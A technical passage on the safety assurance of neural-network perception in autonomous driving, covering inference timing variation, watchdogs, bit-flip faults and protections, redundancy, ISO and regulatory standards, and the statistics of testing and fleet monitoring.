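*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) reports run times for the lane-detection network LaneNet. The network took 82 ms on average and less than 160 ms in over 95% of runs, but the slowest run took 340 ms. An engineer who looked only at the average would wrongly expect LaneNet to meet a 100 ms deadline every time.

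A frame can also take longer than the slowest one observed in testing. Suppose one frame in 50,000 stalls. A test of 2,000 frames has only a 4% chance of including a stall, but a car that processes ten frames a second will have one about every 83 minutes. Even if a test of 100,000 frames has no late ones, it shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3 in 100,000 are late. That could still mean about one late frame an hour, and the evidence is weaker if stalls come in bursts.

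A worst-case execution time (WCET) is a limit that no run can exceed. Engineers can calculate it if they know the largest possible number of steps and the longest time each step can take. The longest step time is hard to determine on a fast processor, where the time for a step depends on what else is using the memory. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) concludes that a single WCET is too pessimistic for such systems, while the slowest measured time plus a margin can be too low.

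An alternative is probabilistic worst-case execution time (WCET), which gives an upper limit on the probability of exceeding each possible time. Engineers can compare that limit with the failure rate they will accept. At 10 frames per second, for example, one late frame per 1,000 hours is one in 36 million. A test of 100,000 frames is too short to confirm such a rate directly, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly the probability falls as frame times increase.

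A car can also react too late even when every part of its system meets its own deadline. In Autoware, an open-source driving system that Yano and Azumi describe, one timer starts object detection every 100 ms and another starts the control program every 30 ms. Data that arrive just after the detection timer fires may wait nearly 100 ms before detection begins.

### Why some frames take longer

Some networks need more computation when a scene contains more objects. Faster R-CNN first proposes candidate objects and then examines each one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its final processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects detected. For YOLOv3, which has no separate proposal stage, the correlation was 0.43. Simulated heavy rain reduced Faster R-CNN's average time from 321 to 309 ms because it found fewer candidates, so a shorter running time in bad weather can indicate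 missed objects.

Several programs may also compete for the same hardware. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the CPU and GPU share one memory bus, as *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that execution time on that board roughly doubled once the number of processes exceeded half the number of CPU cores.

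Giving each network its own chip would avoid this, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System*, consider it too expensive for mass-produced cars. They instead divide one chip into blocks and give a network more blocks when it runs slowly. Moving a network between blocks takes time, and frequent moves wasted 17% to 44% of the chip's capacity under an existing method. Restricting when and where networks could move cut the waste below 1.2%.

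The operating system can cause much longer delays. The CPU normally receives each camera frame, starts the GPU's work and waits for the result, so a stall on the CPU holds up the GPU. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, ran a small image classifier 50,000 times while other programs kept the disk and memory busy. The median time was 0.83 ms, but the slowest run took 98 ms longer than the fastest, although the program had a CPU core to itself. When the GPU ran the whole loop without the CPU, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs was at most 0.09 ms for each of five classifiers. Competition for memory inside the GPU remains, so the 0.09 ms figure is a measurement and not a proved limit.

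Heat builds up slowly, so a short test can miss its effect. *ThermE* (2026) reports that a small computer running a language model continuously cut its GPU clock speed by 6.7% after 22 minutes, at a chip temperature of 98.6 °C. At that speed, a task limited by the GPU clock would take 102 ms instead of 95 ms and miss a 100 ms deadline. Whether a chip slows down also depends on its workload. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) cites a test at 40 °C in which a Jetson AGX Orin slowed down under an artificial stress program but not while running a YOLOv8 detector, which drew about half the power. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) points out that engineers can't safely disable this slowdown, because the chip could overheat.

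### FALCON's timing formula

*FALCON*, the camera system that maps occupied space, runs on an FPGA board, whose circuits engineers can configure to do the same work for every frame. Its time limit has three parts:

*time limit = host time + sum over stages of (clock cycles ÷ clock frequency) + transfer time*

Host time is the time the board's CPU takes to manage the work, and transfer time is the time it takes to move data. The formula gives a true limit only if each stage takes the same number of cycles for every scene, so *FALCON* uses an occupancy network that does a fixed amount of computation.

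Two operations run on circuits designed for this project. One projects the camera features onto the map, and its arithmetic takes about 0.93 million cycles, or 4.7 ms at 200 MHz. The other enlarges the map twice per frame, and its arithmetic takes 3.4 ms each time. These calculated minimums total 11.6 ms, but including memory access, the two operations took about 92 ms. When other programs overloaded the memory, the slowest projection alone took 88.7 ms.

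The remaining stages have no calculated limit, so *FALCON* measured how much their times vary. In the main comparison, each device processed the same image 100,000 times with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. The table shows the worst run on each device.

| Device | Slowest frame ÷ median frame |
|---|---|
| FPGA board | 1.4 |
| RTX 4090, a desktop GPU | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 4.4 |
| L4, a data-centre GPU | 23.6 |

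The input never changed, so the variation must come from the hardware and its software. The comparison favours the FPGA because it had no other work, while the data-centre GPUs were in shared computers. Another GPU had a ratio of only 1.07 when it ran nothing else and 2.13 when a second program was using it. The CPU may also have caused some of the slow GPU frames, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' tests. The FPGA board also had trouble with its CPU. Under load, the usual remedy of giving the program real-time priority raised the ratio to between 3.6 and 4.1, while reserving CPU cores for the program kept the ratio at 1.08.

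### Republishing the last output

A watchdog is a timer that acts when a program fails to finish in time. *FALCON*'s watchdog has a 100 ms deadline and works as follows:

1. While there is time to spare, the program takes the last output and shifts it to allow for the car's own movement.
2. If the new output arrives before the deadline, the program publishes it.
3. Otherwise, the watchdog publishes the shifted output, marked as stale.

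The deadline tests used six passes of ResNet-50 per frame in place of the real network. The median frame took 95.5 ms and the slowest took 169 ms. Without the watchdog, 0.07% of frames were late over three runs of 100,000 frames, or about 25 an hour at ten frames a second. The proportion of late frames also depended on what the board had been doing beforehand, and reached 0.67% in a run straight after other work.

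In three further runs with the watchdog, every frame had an output within 110.2 ms. The extra 10.2 ms arose because the watchdog itself runs on the CPU and sometimes woke up late. *FALCON* suggests a hardware timer to remove this delay but does not include one.

Stale outputs are less accurate. *FALCON*'s recall for space occupied by pedestrians fell from 14.8% to 11.6% when the output was half a second old, and to 8.1% when it was a second old. If 0.088% of frames are late, as in one of the watchdog runs, the average loss is only about 0.003 percentage points. But a pedestrian who first comes into view during a late frame is missing from the old output. The calculation also assumes that late frames are no more common in difficult scenes, which is reasonable only if the network does the same amount of computation for every frame. Marking an output as stale helps only if the planner responds,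 for example by slowing down.

### The full pipeline takes 1.3 seconds

The real occupancy network is far too slow to meet the 100 ms deadline on this board. The table gives the total of the measured times for its stages.

| Stage | Median time | Calculated limit on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting features from six images | 273 ms | – |
| Projecting them onto the map | 53 ms | 4.7 ms |
| Processing the map | 399 ms | – |
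| Enlarging the map twice | 39 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Final prediction | 505 ms | – |
| Total | about 1,270 ms | 11.6 ms |

The calculated part accounts for less than 1% of the total time, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 34 m. Smaller images would not solve the problem, because the time to process the map doesn't depend on image size. Halving the image size without retraining also cut the accuracy score from 20.5 to 4.3.

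A shared data-centre GPU ran the same occupancy network over 2,000 frames with a median time of 33.5 ms and a maximum of 57.5 ms. It was less consistent than the FPGA but met the deadline every time, so a low ratio of slowest to median frame time is not enough reason to choose a device. But a 2,000-frame test is too short to rule out rare stalls, and that GPU draws far too much power for most cars. *FALCON*'s more useful result is the watchdog, which would work with any network and processor as long as its timer is reliable.

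### Uncertainty estimates that take extra time

Repeating the forward pass a fixed number of times adds a predictable amount of time to every frame. Running an ensemble only when the network's output is uncertain saves time on average, but takes the most time in the hardest scenes.

Suppose a detector takes 15 ms per pass and makes four more passes when its first answer is uncertain. If this happens in 2% of frames, the average is 16.2 ms, but every uncertain frame takes 75 ms. During an hour of fog, nearly all frames might take that long. With a 50 ms deadline, the watchdog would then keep republishing old outputs, and the car would miss new objects in the conditions where detecting them matters most.

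Engineers can avoid this by reserving 75 ms for every frame or by choosing a single-pass method, such as several output heads or a distilled student. Alternatively, if the extra passes have not finished by the deadline, the car could use the first answer and treat it as uncertain.

Extra computation is easier to plan for when it depends on the map rather than on the network's uncertainty, because engineers know before the drive where the traffic lights are, but not where the detector's uncertainty will be high. Weng and Yun tested a network that used reduced-size images for most of the route and full-size ones near traffic lights. In one comparison, the car ran 15 red lights with this network, compared with 42 when it used reduced-size images throughout.

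### One flipped bit

Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory. An attacker may also be able to flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, a technique called Rowhammer. A flip in an activation usually affects one frame, but a flip in a stored weight affects every frame until the program reloads the weight.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is and on the number format. An INT8 weight uses its top bit for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16 and down to 1, so flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 quantisation steps. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that changes from 85 to −43. In floating point, some bits store an exponent, and flipping one of those multiplies or divides the number by a power of two.

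| Stored number | Lowest bit flipped | Most harmful bit flipped |
|---|---|---|
| INT8: 85 | 84 | −43 |
| FP32: 0.078125 | 0.0781250075 | about 2.7 × 10³⁷ |

A single bit flip can make a floating-point weight large enough to dominate its sum, whereas a flipped INT8 weight stays within the range that quantisation allows. However, an INT8 network also needs scales to convert its integers back into real numbers. If the chip stores these scales in floating point, a flipped exponent bit in one of them can corrupt a whole channel or layer.

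### Bit flips in a driving network

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped bits in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, while it drove in CARLA. They flipped two bits at a time because standard error correction can repair only one. The network has too many possible pairs to test them all, so they searched for harmful ones:

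1. Estimate each weight's influence on the planned path, as (gradient × weight)², and keep the 100 most influential weights.
2. Flip each candidate bit in turn and measure how far the planned path moves, for example to the left.
3. Keep the most harmful flip, then search for the second.

They applied the flips at dangerous moments, such as when the car was already close to a slower one. The table gives the percentage of simulated drives with each outcome.

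| Flipped bits | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two at random | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two in the 20 most influential weights | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Two found by the search | 76.0 | 24.5 | 61.0 |

The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. When the bits were chosen by search but the timing was random, side collisions still occurred in 59% of drives.

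In these comparisons, Zhao and colleagues' random flips changed only sign bits, which set whether a weight is positive or negative. Their search could also choose exponent bits, which do far more damage when flipped. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from the type of bit, and a random fault in an exponent could do more harm than the random flips in the table, which look harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point versions of openpilot but no INT8 version.

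Faults outside the detector can be more dangerous than faults in it. In the tests that Yuan and Kurdahi report, bit flips caused the most failed drives when they hit the control program, fewer when they hit planning and the fewest when they hit perception. A wrong steering command affects the car immediately, while later frames may correct a wrong detection. Control programs are also small compared with neural networks, so protecting them by computing everything twice adds little computation.

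### Protecting weights and computations

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, typically 8 for every 64. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the memory can restore it. If two flip, the memory detects an error but can't locate it. The car could then reload the weights from a protected copy if its software responds to the warning. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the car kept driving with the damaged weights, so the results show what happens without such a response.

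Memory checks don't catch faults in the arithmetic itself. To detect those, the chip can do a calculation twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the work. The two calculations need separate copies of the weights, because a flipped bit in a shared copy would produce the same wrong answer twice. Integer results should match exactly, but floating-point results can depend on the order of additions, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Faults that change the result by less than the tolerance can go undetected.

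Limiting activations adds less overhead. Engineers record the largest normal value in each layer, and the chip cuts off anything above it. This stops a weight of 10³⁷ from swamping the later layers, but a weight that has changed from 85 to −43 may produce activations within the normal range. INT8 networks already clamp their activations, and *FALCON* clips them at 32. Tighter limits would increase the risk, described earlier, of clipping the activations of unfamiliar objects.

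Fault-aware training flips random bits during learning so that the network depends less on any single weight. Like Klein's training with hardware noise, it should help mainly against faults that resemble the simulated ones. It is also harder than training for quantisation, because rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, while flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps.

### Proving that a flip does no harm

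BFAVerifier, a program by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, checks whether flipping bits in one weight of a quantised network can change the network's answer. For example, a 4-bit weight of −1 is stored as 1111, and flipping one bit turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. BFAVerifier treats the weight as a range, so it doesn't have to check each altered network separately. It then calculates bounds on the outputs, much like the linear bounds used for robustness proofs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range into smaller ones. As a last resort, an exact solver can determine whether the answer can change.

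In tests on handwritten-digit classifiers with 8-bit weights, the bounds alone proved 99.0% of the sampled parameters safe against a single bit flip for unchanged images, and 96.2% when the proof also had to cover small changes to the image. The calculation took about 15 GPU hours for all the 8-bit tests, compared with 488 for checking every possible flip separately.

Protection should focus on the weights without a proof, although they are not necessarily dangerous. If 3.8% of the weights in Karjol and Hanna's small pedestrian detector remained unproved, about 430,000 weights would need protection, taking up 0.4 MB at INT8. A car could store these in specially protected memory or check them more often.

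It is uncertain whether the method would do as well on such a detector. Zhang, Huang and colleagues expect looser bounds for convolutional networks, and their largest test network had 6 million parameters. They also assume floating-point arithmetic once the weights have been read, so the proof does not cover a chip that calculates in integers. Proving each weight safe separately also does not cover two flips in different weights, which Zhao and colleagues' search can produce.

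### A second computer

If a whole chip fails, the car needs another one that can at least bring it to a stop. In Waymo's paired design, both halves of the computer normally run full workloads in parallel. Waymo does not say how long one half needs to take over from the other. At 60 mph, a car would travel about 13 m during a half-second gap in commands.

A disagreement between two computers reveals a fault but not which computer is wrong. To identify the faulty one, the car can use other signs, such as a memory error or a missed deadline, or it can add a third computer and go with the majority. If both computers run the same network, they will make the same mistake about an unfamiliar object, so the second one protects against hardware faults but not gaps in the training data.

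A simpler backup only has to stop the car. In the Autoware design that Yano and Azumi describe, a second computer holds copies of some of the localisation, planning and control software. It estimates the car's position from its movement and carries out an emergency stop. The copies do not include object detection, so the car may have to stop without current information about people in its path. Yano and Azumi argue that this emergency function must have the highest priority, because the car will need it when its other programs are failing.

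## Testing on the target hardware and the safety case

Robustness tests, proofs, timing measurements and backup computers each deal with part of the risk. The manufacturer has to combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. International standards describe what the argument should cover but leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer.

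### Faults, and harm without a fault

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at night because its detector missed them. If a flipped bit had changed one of the detector's weights, the accident falls under ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but not how well a system performs when it works as designed, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. If the computer worked correctly but the network had never learned to recognise people in the dark, the accident falls under ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system's inherent limitations and excludes faults and cybersecurity threats, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

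ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It covers networks whose outputs are not good enough, systematic errors such as software bugs, and random hardware errors such as the flipped bit.

All three documents are due to change. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers supporting processes such as change management. The revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July, and ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

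### Binding rules in late 2026

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but vehicle regulations are binding. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to consider both faults and harm that can occur without a fault, and it sets some concrete targets. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h.

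The EU's scheme for such vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the European Commission plans to lift that limit.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible test environments and continuous monitoring of cars in use, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185, which falls under an agreement where countries accept each other's approvals, cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a United Nations notice (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month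 after adoption. The United States, Canada and China voted for identical rules under a second agreement without mutual recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

China has also issued a mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves, with or without a driver ready to take over. From 1 July 2027, it will require a review of the manufacturer's safety documents and confirmatory tests by outside organisations, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

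The UN rules do not cover driver assistance systems, which many pedestrian detectors are part of. A separate Chinese standard for combined driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. In the European Union, UN Regulation 171 applies to cars that have driver control assistance.

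### From a missed stop sign to a score of 0.90

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through part of the specification for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for BSI, Britain's national standards body. It gets from the hazard to the network in five steps:

1. The car might drive past a stop sign, or brake for one that isn't there and cause a rear-end collision.
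2. Safety engineers set a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins leaves the number open.
3. From the frame rate, speed and braking distance, they work out what the detector must do. It has to find signs on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 m, and place them within 1.2 m of their true position. Another requirement limits false detections.
4. They turn these requirements into a single score for the network, an average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs.
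5. The network must keep that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The training data came from about 52,000 images of German roads. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use, and added synthetic images to make up for a lack of heavy rain. A separate group assembled the verification images, with extra examples of extreme and combined conditions. In tests with simulated haze, the chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

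The link between steps 3 and 4 is weak. A detector that finds 90% of signs and never gives a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the network requirement but not the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins says engineers must justify choosing 0.90, but does not include the calculation.

The percentage of frames in which a detector finds a sign doesn't determine how many signs the car misses. A car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 80 m before a sign in 6 seconds, or 60 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that finds signs in 95% of frames could miss three frames of every sign, which is probably harmless, or all 60 frames of one sign in 20.

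The fog evidence has a similar gap. Hawkins does not convert a haze level of 0.5 into a visibility in metres, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that results in simulated fog were a poor predictor of performance in real fog. Hawkins suggests that developers might have to restrict the system to fog up to a certain level. The car would then need to recognise when fog exceeds that level, which Taylor and colleagues' camera-based estimators could not do reliably.

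Hawkins leaves hardware faults to other analyses. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires engineers to identify how the target hardware differs from the development computer and evaluate the effect on safety, but the stop-sign example omits this step. ISO's August 2024 draft covers it in a section headed "Analysis for differences".

### Four tests of a pedestrian detector

The EU rule provides a starting point for a pedestrian detector. A car at 60 km/h that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 31.5 m to stop. Its detector must therefore recognise a crossing pedestrian from at least 32 m away in all conditions where the car may drive at that speed.

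Engineers can check whether the installed detector is as good as the original by running the same labelled recordings through four versions, without changing any thresholds:

1. The FP32 model on a workstation provides the baseline.
2. Simulated INT8 on the workstation shows the effect of rounding and clipping.
3. The compiled engine on the car's board, cool and with no other programs running, shows the effect of the compiler and the chip.
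4. The same engine on the same board, in a heat chamber and with the car's other programs running, shows the effect of heat and load. Its answers should be the same, so any changes point to late frames or hardware faults.

Simulation can't replace the third test. In *AERIAL*, the simulated and real INT8 predictions agreed in only 95% to 98% of cases.

The table gives invented results for 10,000 pedestrians, each from a separate encounter. An answer that arrives after the 50 ms deadline counts as a miss. Changed answers are those that differ from the previous column.

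| | FP32 | Simulated INT8 | Engine, cool and idle | Engine, hot and loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clear weather (of 6,000) | 5,400 | 5,430 | 5,424 | 5,400 |
| Found at night (of 3,000) | 2,100 | 2,085 | 2,070 | 2,058 |
| Found in fog (of 1,000) | 600 | 585 | 570 | 566 |
| Found in total | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,064 | 8,024 |
| Newly missed | – | 400 | 90 | 40 |
| Newly found | – | 400 | 54 | 0 |
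| Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False fallbacks per hour | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar images that trigger the fallback | 84% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Slowest frame | – | – | 19 ms | 140 ms |

Average recall is 81% before and after simulated quantisation, although 800 answers have changed. Suppose 270 of the changes are in clear weather, 345 at night and 185 in fog. Then 4.5% of the clear-weather answers have changed, compared with 18.5% of the answers in fog.

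In fog, the detector misses 100 pedestrians it previously found and finds 85 it previously missed. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a typical difference would be about √185, or 14, so the net loss of 15 could be due to chance. Engineers would need more foggy recordings to tell whether it is. They should also look at the 100 new misses individually, because missing someone 32 m away is more serious than missing someone 90 m away, and a cluster of people with umbrellas would suggest a specific weakness.

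False and justified fallbacks have both become rarer. If quantisation has lowered all the uncertainty scores by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount can restore both rates. Engineers would have to check this on separate recordings.

Comparing only the first and last columns would show that 76 fewer pedestrians were found, but not why. Fixing the drop of 40 in the last test requires better cooling or scheduling, and retraining the network would not help.

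### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a detector recognises every pedestrian in time in *n* independent encounters. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 300 encounters and no failures, the limit is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

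Neighbouring video frames are not independent trials, because a detector that finds a person in one frame will probably find them in the next. Suppose a detector misses no one in a 3,000-frame recording that shows 60 people for 50 frames each. Counting frames gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate, while counting people gives 3/60, or 5%. Even 5% is too optimistic if all 60 people were on the same street on the same evening.

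The trials also have to resemble future driving, and engineers must not have used them to improve the detector. If a team finds three failures, retrains the network on those cases and then passes the same test, the 3/*n* rule no longer applies and the team needs new recordings.

Test driving alone can't prove that a car is safe enough. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. By the rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, at an assumed average of 30 mph, come to 6.7 million hours, less than a quarter of the hours needed. Manufacturers therefore also have to use evidence from more frequent events, such as late detections and near misses, and justify the link between these events and deaths.

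### Renewing the evidence after a change

Evidence from earlier steps stays valid after a late change, but changing the weights affects nearly every later step. The table shows how this applies to the four tests above.

| Change | What can differ | What to renew | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compiler version | Order of additions, merged layers, speed | Both engine tests, and any proof for a particular build | FP32 and simulated INT8 results |
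| New chip | The same, plus heat, memory and hardware faults | Both engine tests, the fault analysis and the time limits | FP32 results, and simulated INT8 results if the new chip rounds in the same way |
| New range-setting sample | Rounding and clipping in every quantised layer | Everything from simulated INT8 onwards, including fallback thresholds and proofs about the integer network | FP32 results |
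| Over-the-air update with new weights | Every output | All four tests, confidence calibration, thresholds and proofs | Vehicle-level requirements, and test recordings that nobody used for the update |

Fuengfusin and colleagues saw a 24-point difference in detection score between two sizes of the sample used to set quantization ranges. A new sample is easy to overlook because neither the training data nor the FP32 weights change.

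Repeating all the tests after every update is expensive, but engineers can automate the first three and reserve the heat chamber for versions they intend to release. They can also set limits in advance on how many outputs may change in each condition. If an update changes only the planner, the detector's outputs should stay identical, and engineers can confirm this quickly by comparing them on stored recordings. They still need to repeat the timing tests because the planner and detector share a computer.

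EU rules require manufacturers to show that their update process complies with UN Regulation 156 and to identify the approved software. The car must also record which software version was running when it made an emergency manoeuvre, had a collision or began stopping because of a failure.

### Monitoring cars in use

These records let a manufacturer compare software versions on real roads. Suppose 1,500 vehicles each drive ten hours a day. If an update cuts false fallbacks from 1.1 to 0.3 per hour, the daily total falls from 16,500 to 4,500, and the improvement is obvious on the first day. Changes in rarer events take much longer to detect. The same vehicles would need about five and a half years to complete 30 million hours, and after each update the manufacturer would have to decide whether the earlier hours still count.

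Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the detector produces no output for them. Engineers can look for people whom the detector first reported at 15 m on an open road, since it must have missed them further away. They can also run stored recordings through a larger network and have annotators check where its detections differ from the car's. Neither method finds people whom both networks missed, so annotators also need to check some randomly chosen recordings.

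Monitoring can also test the assumptions behind the safety case. If the engineers assumed that fog makes up 1% of driving and the fleet records 4%, the detector's average failure rate in use will be higher than they calculated, even if its performance in fog matches the tests.

### Whether anyone can justify the thresholds

ISO states in its introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on a separate argument for each project. The UN rules also depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the UN approach with the use of a single performance metric.

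Universal thresholds are best avoided because a miss rate that is tolerable in a slow shuttle with lidar may be deadly in a fast car that relies on one camera. A score also reflects performance only on the recordings used in the test, and developers can improve it without making the car safer.

Tests need thresholds because a system cannot fail a test without one. Hawkins lists pass/fail criteria for every test case among the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. If manufacturers choose the criteria after seeing the results, they can make almost any system pass. For automated valet parking, the EU amendment makes the approval authority responsible for setting these criteria.

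ISO's objection is convincing for thresholds meant to suit every car, but less so for thresholds set for a particular car in stated conditions. The 32 m detection distance follows from the car's speed, reaction time and braking. How often the detector may fail at that distance depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, which a regulator can decide openly and in advance.

Uncertainty thresholds are harder to justify because nobody can observe the correct amount of model uncertainty. A rule such as "slow down above 0.5 bits" can be justified only by its effects. Engineers can measure how often the rule slows the car unnecessarily by recording enough ordinary driving, but they can measure how well it detects unfamiliar scenes only with the scenes they have thought to collect.
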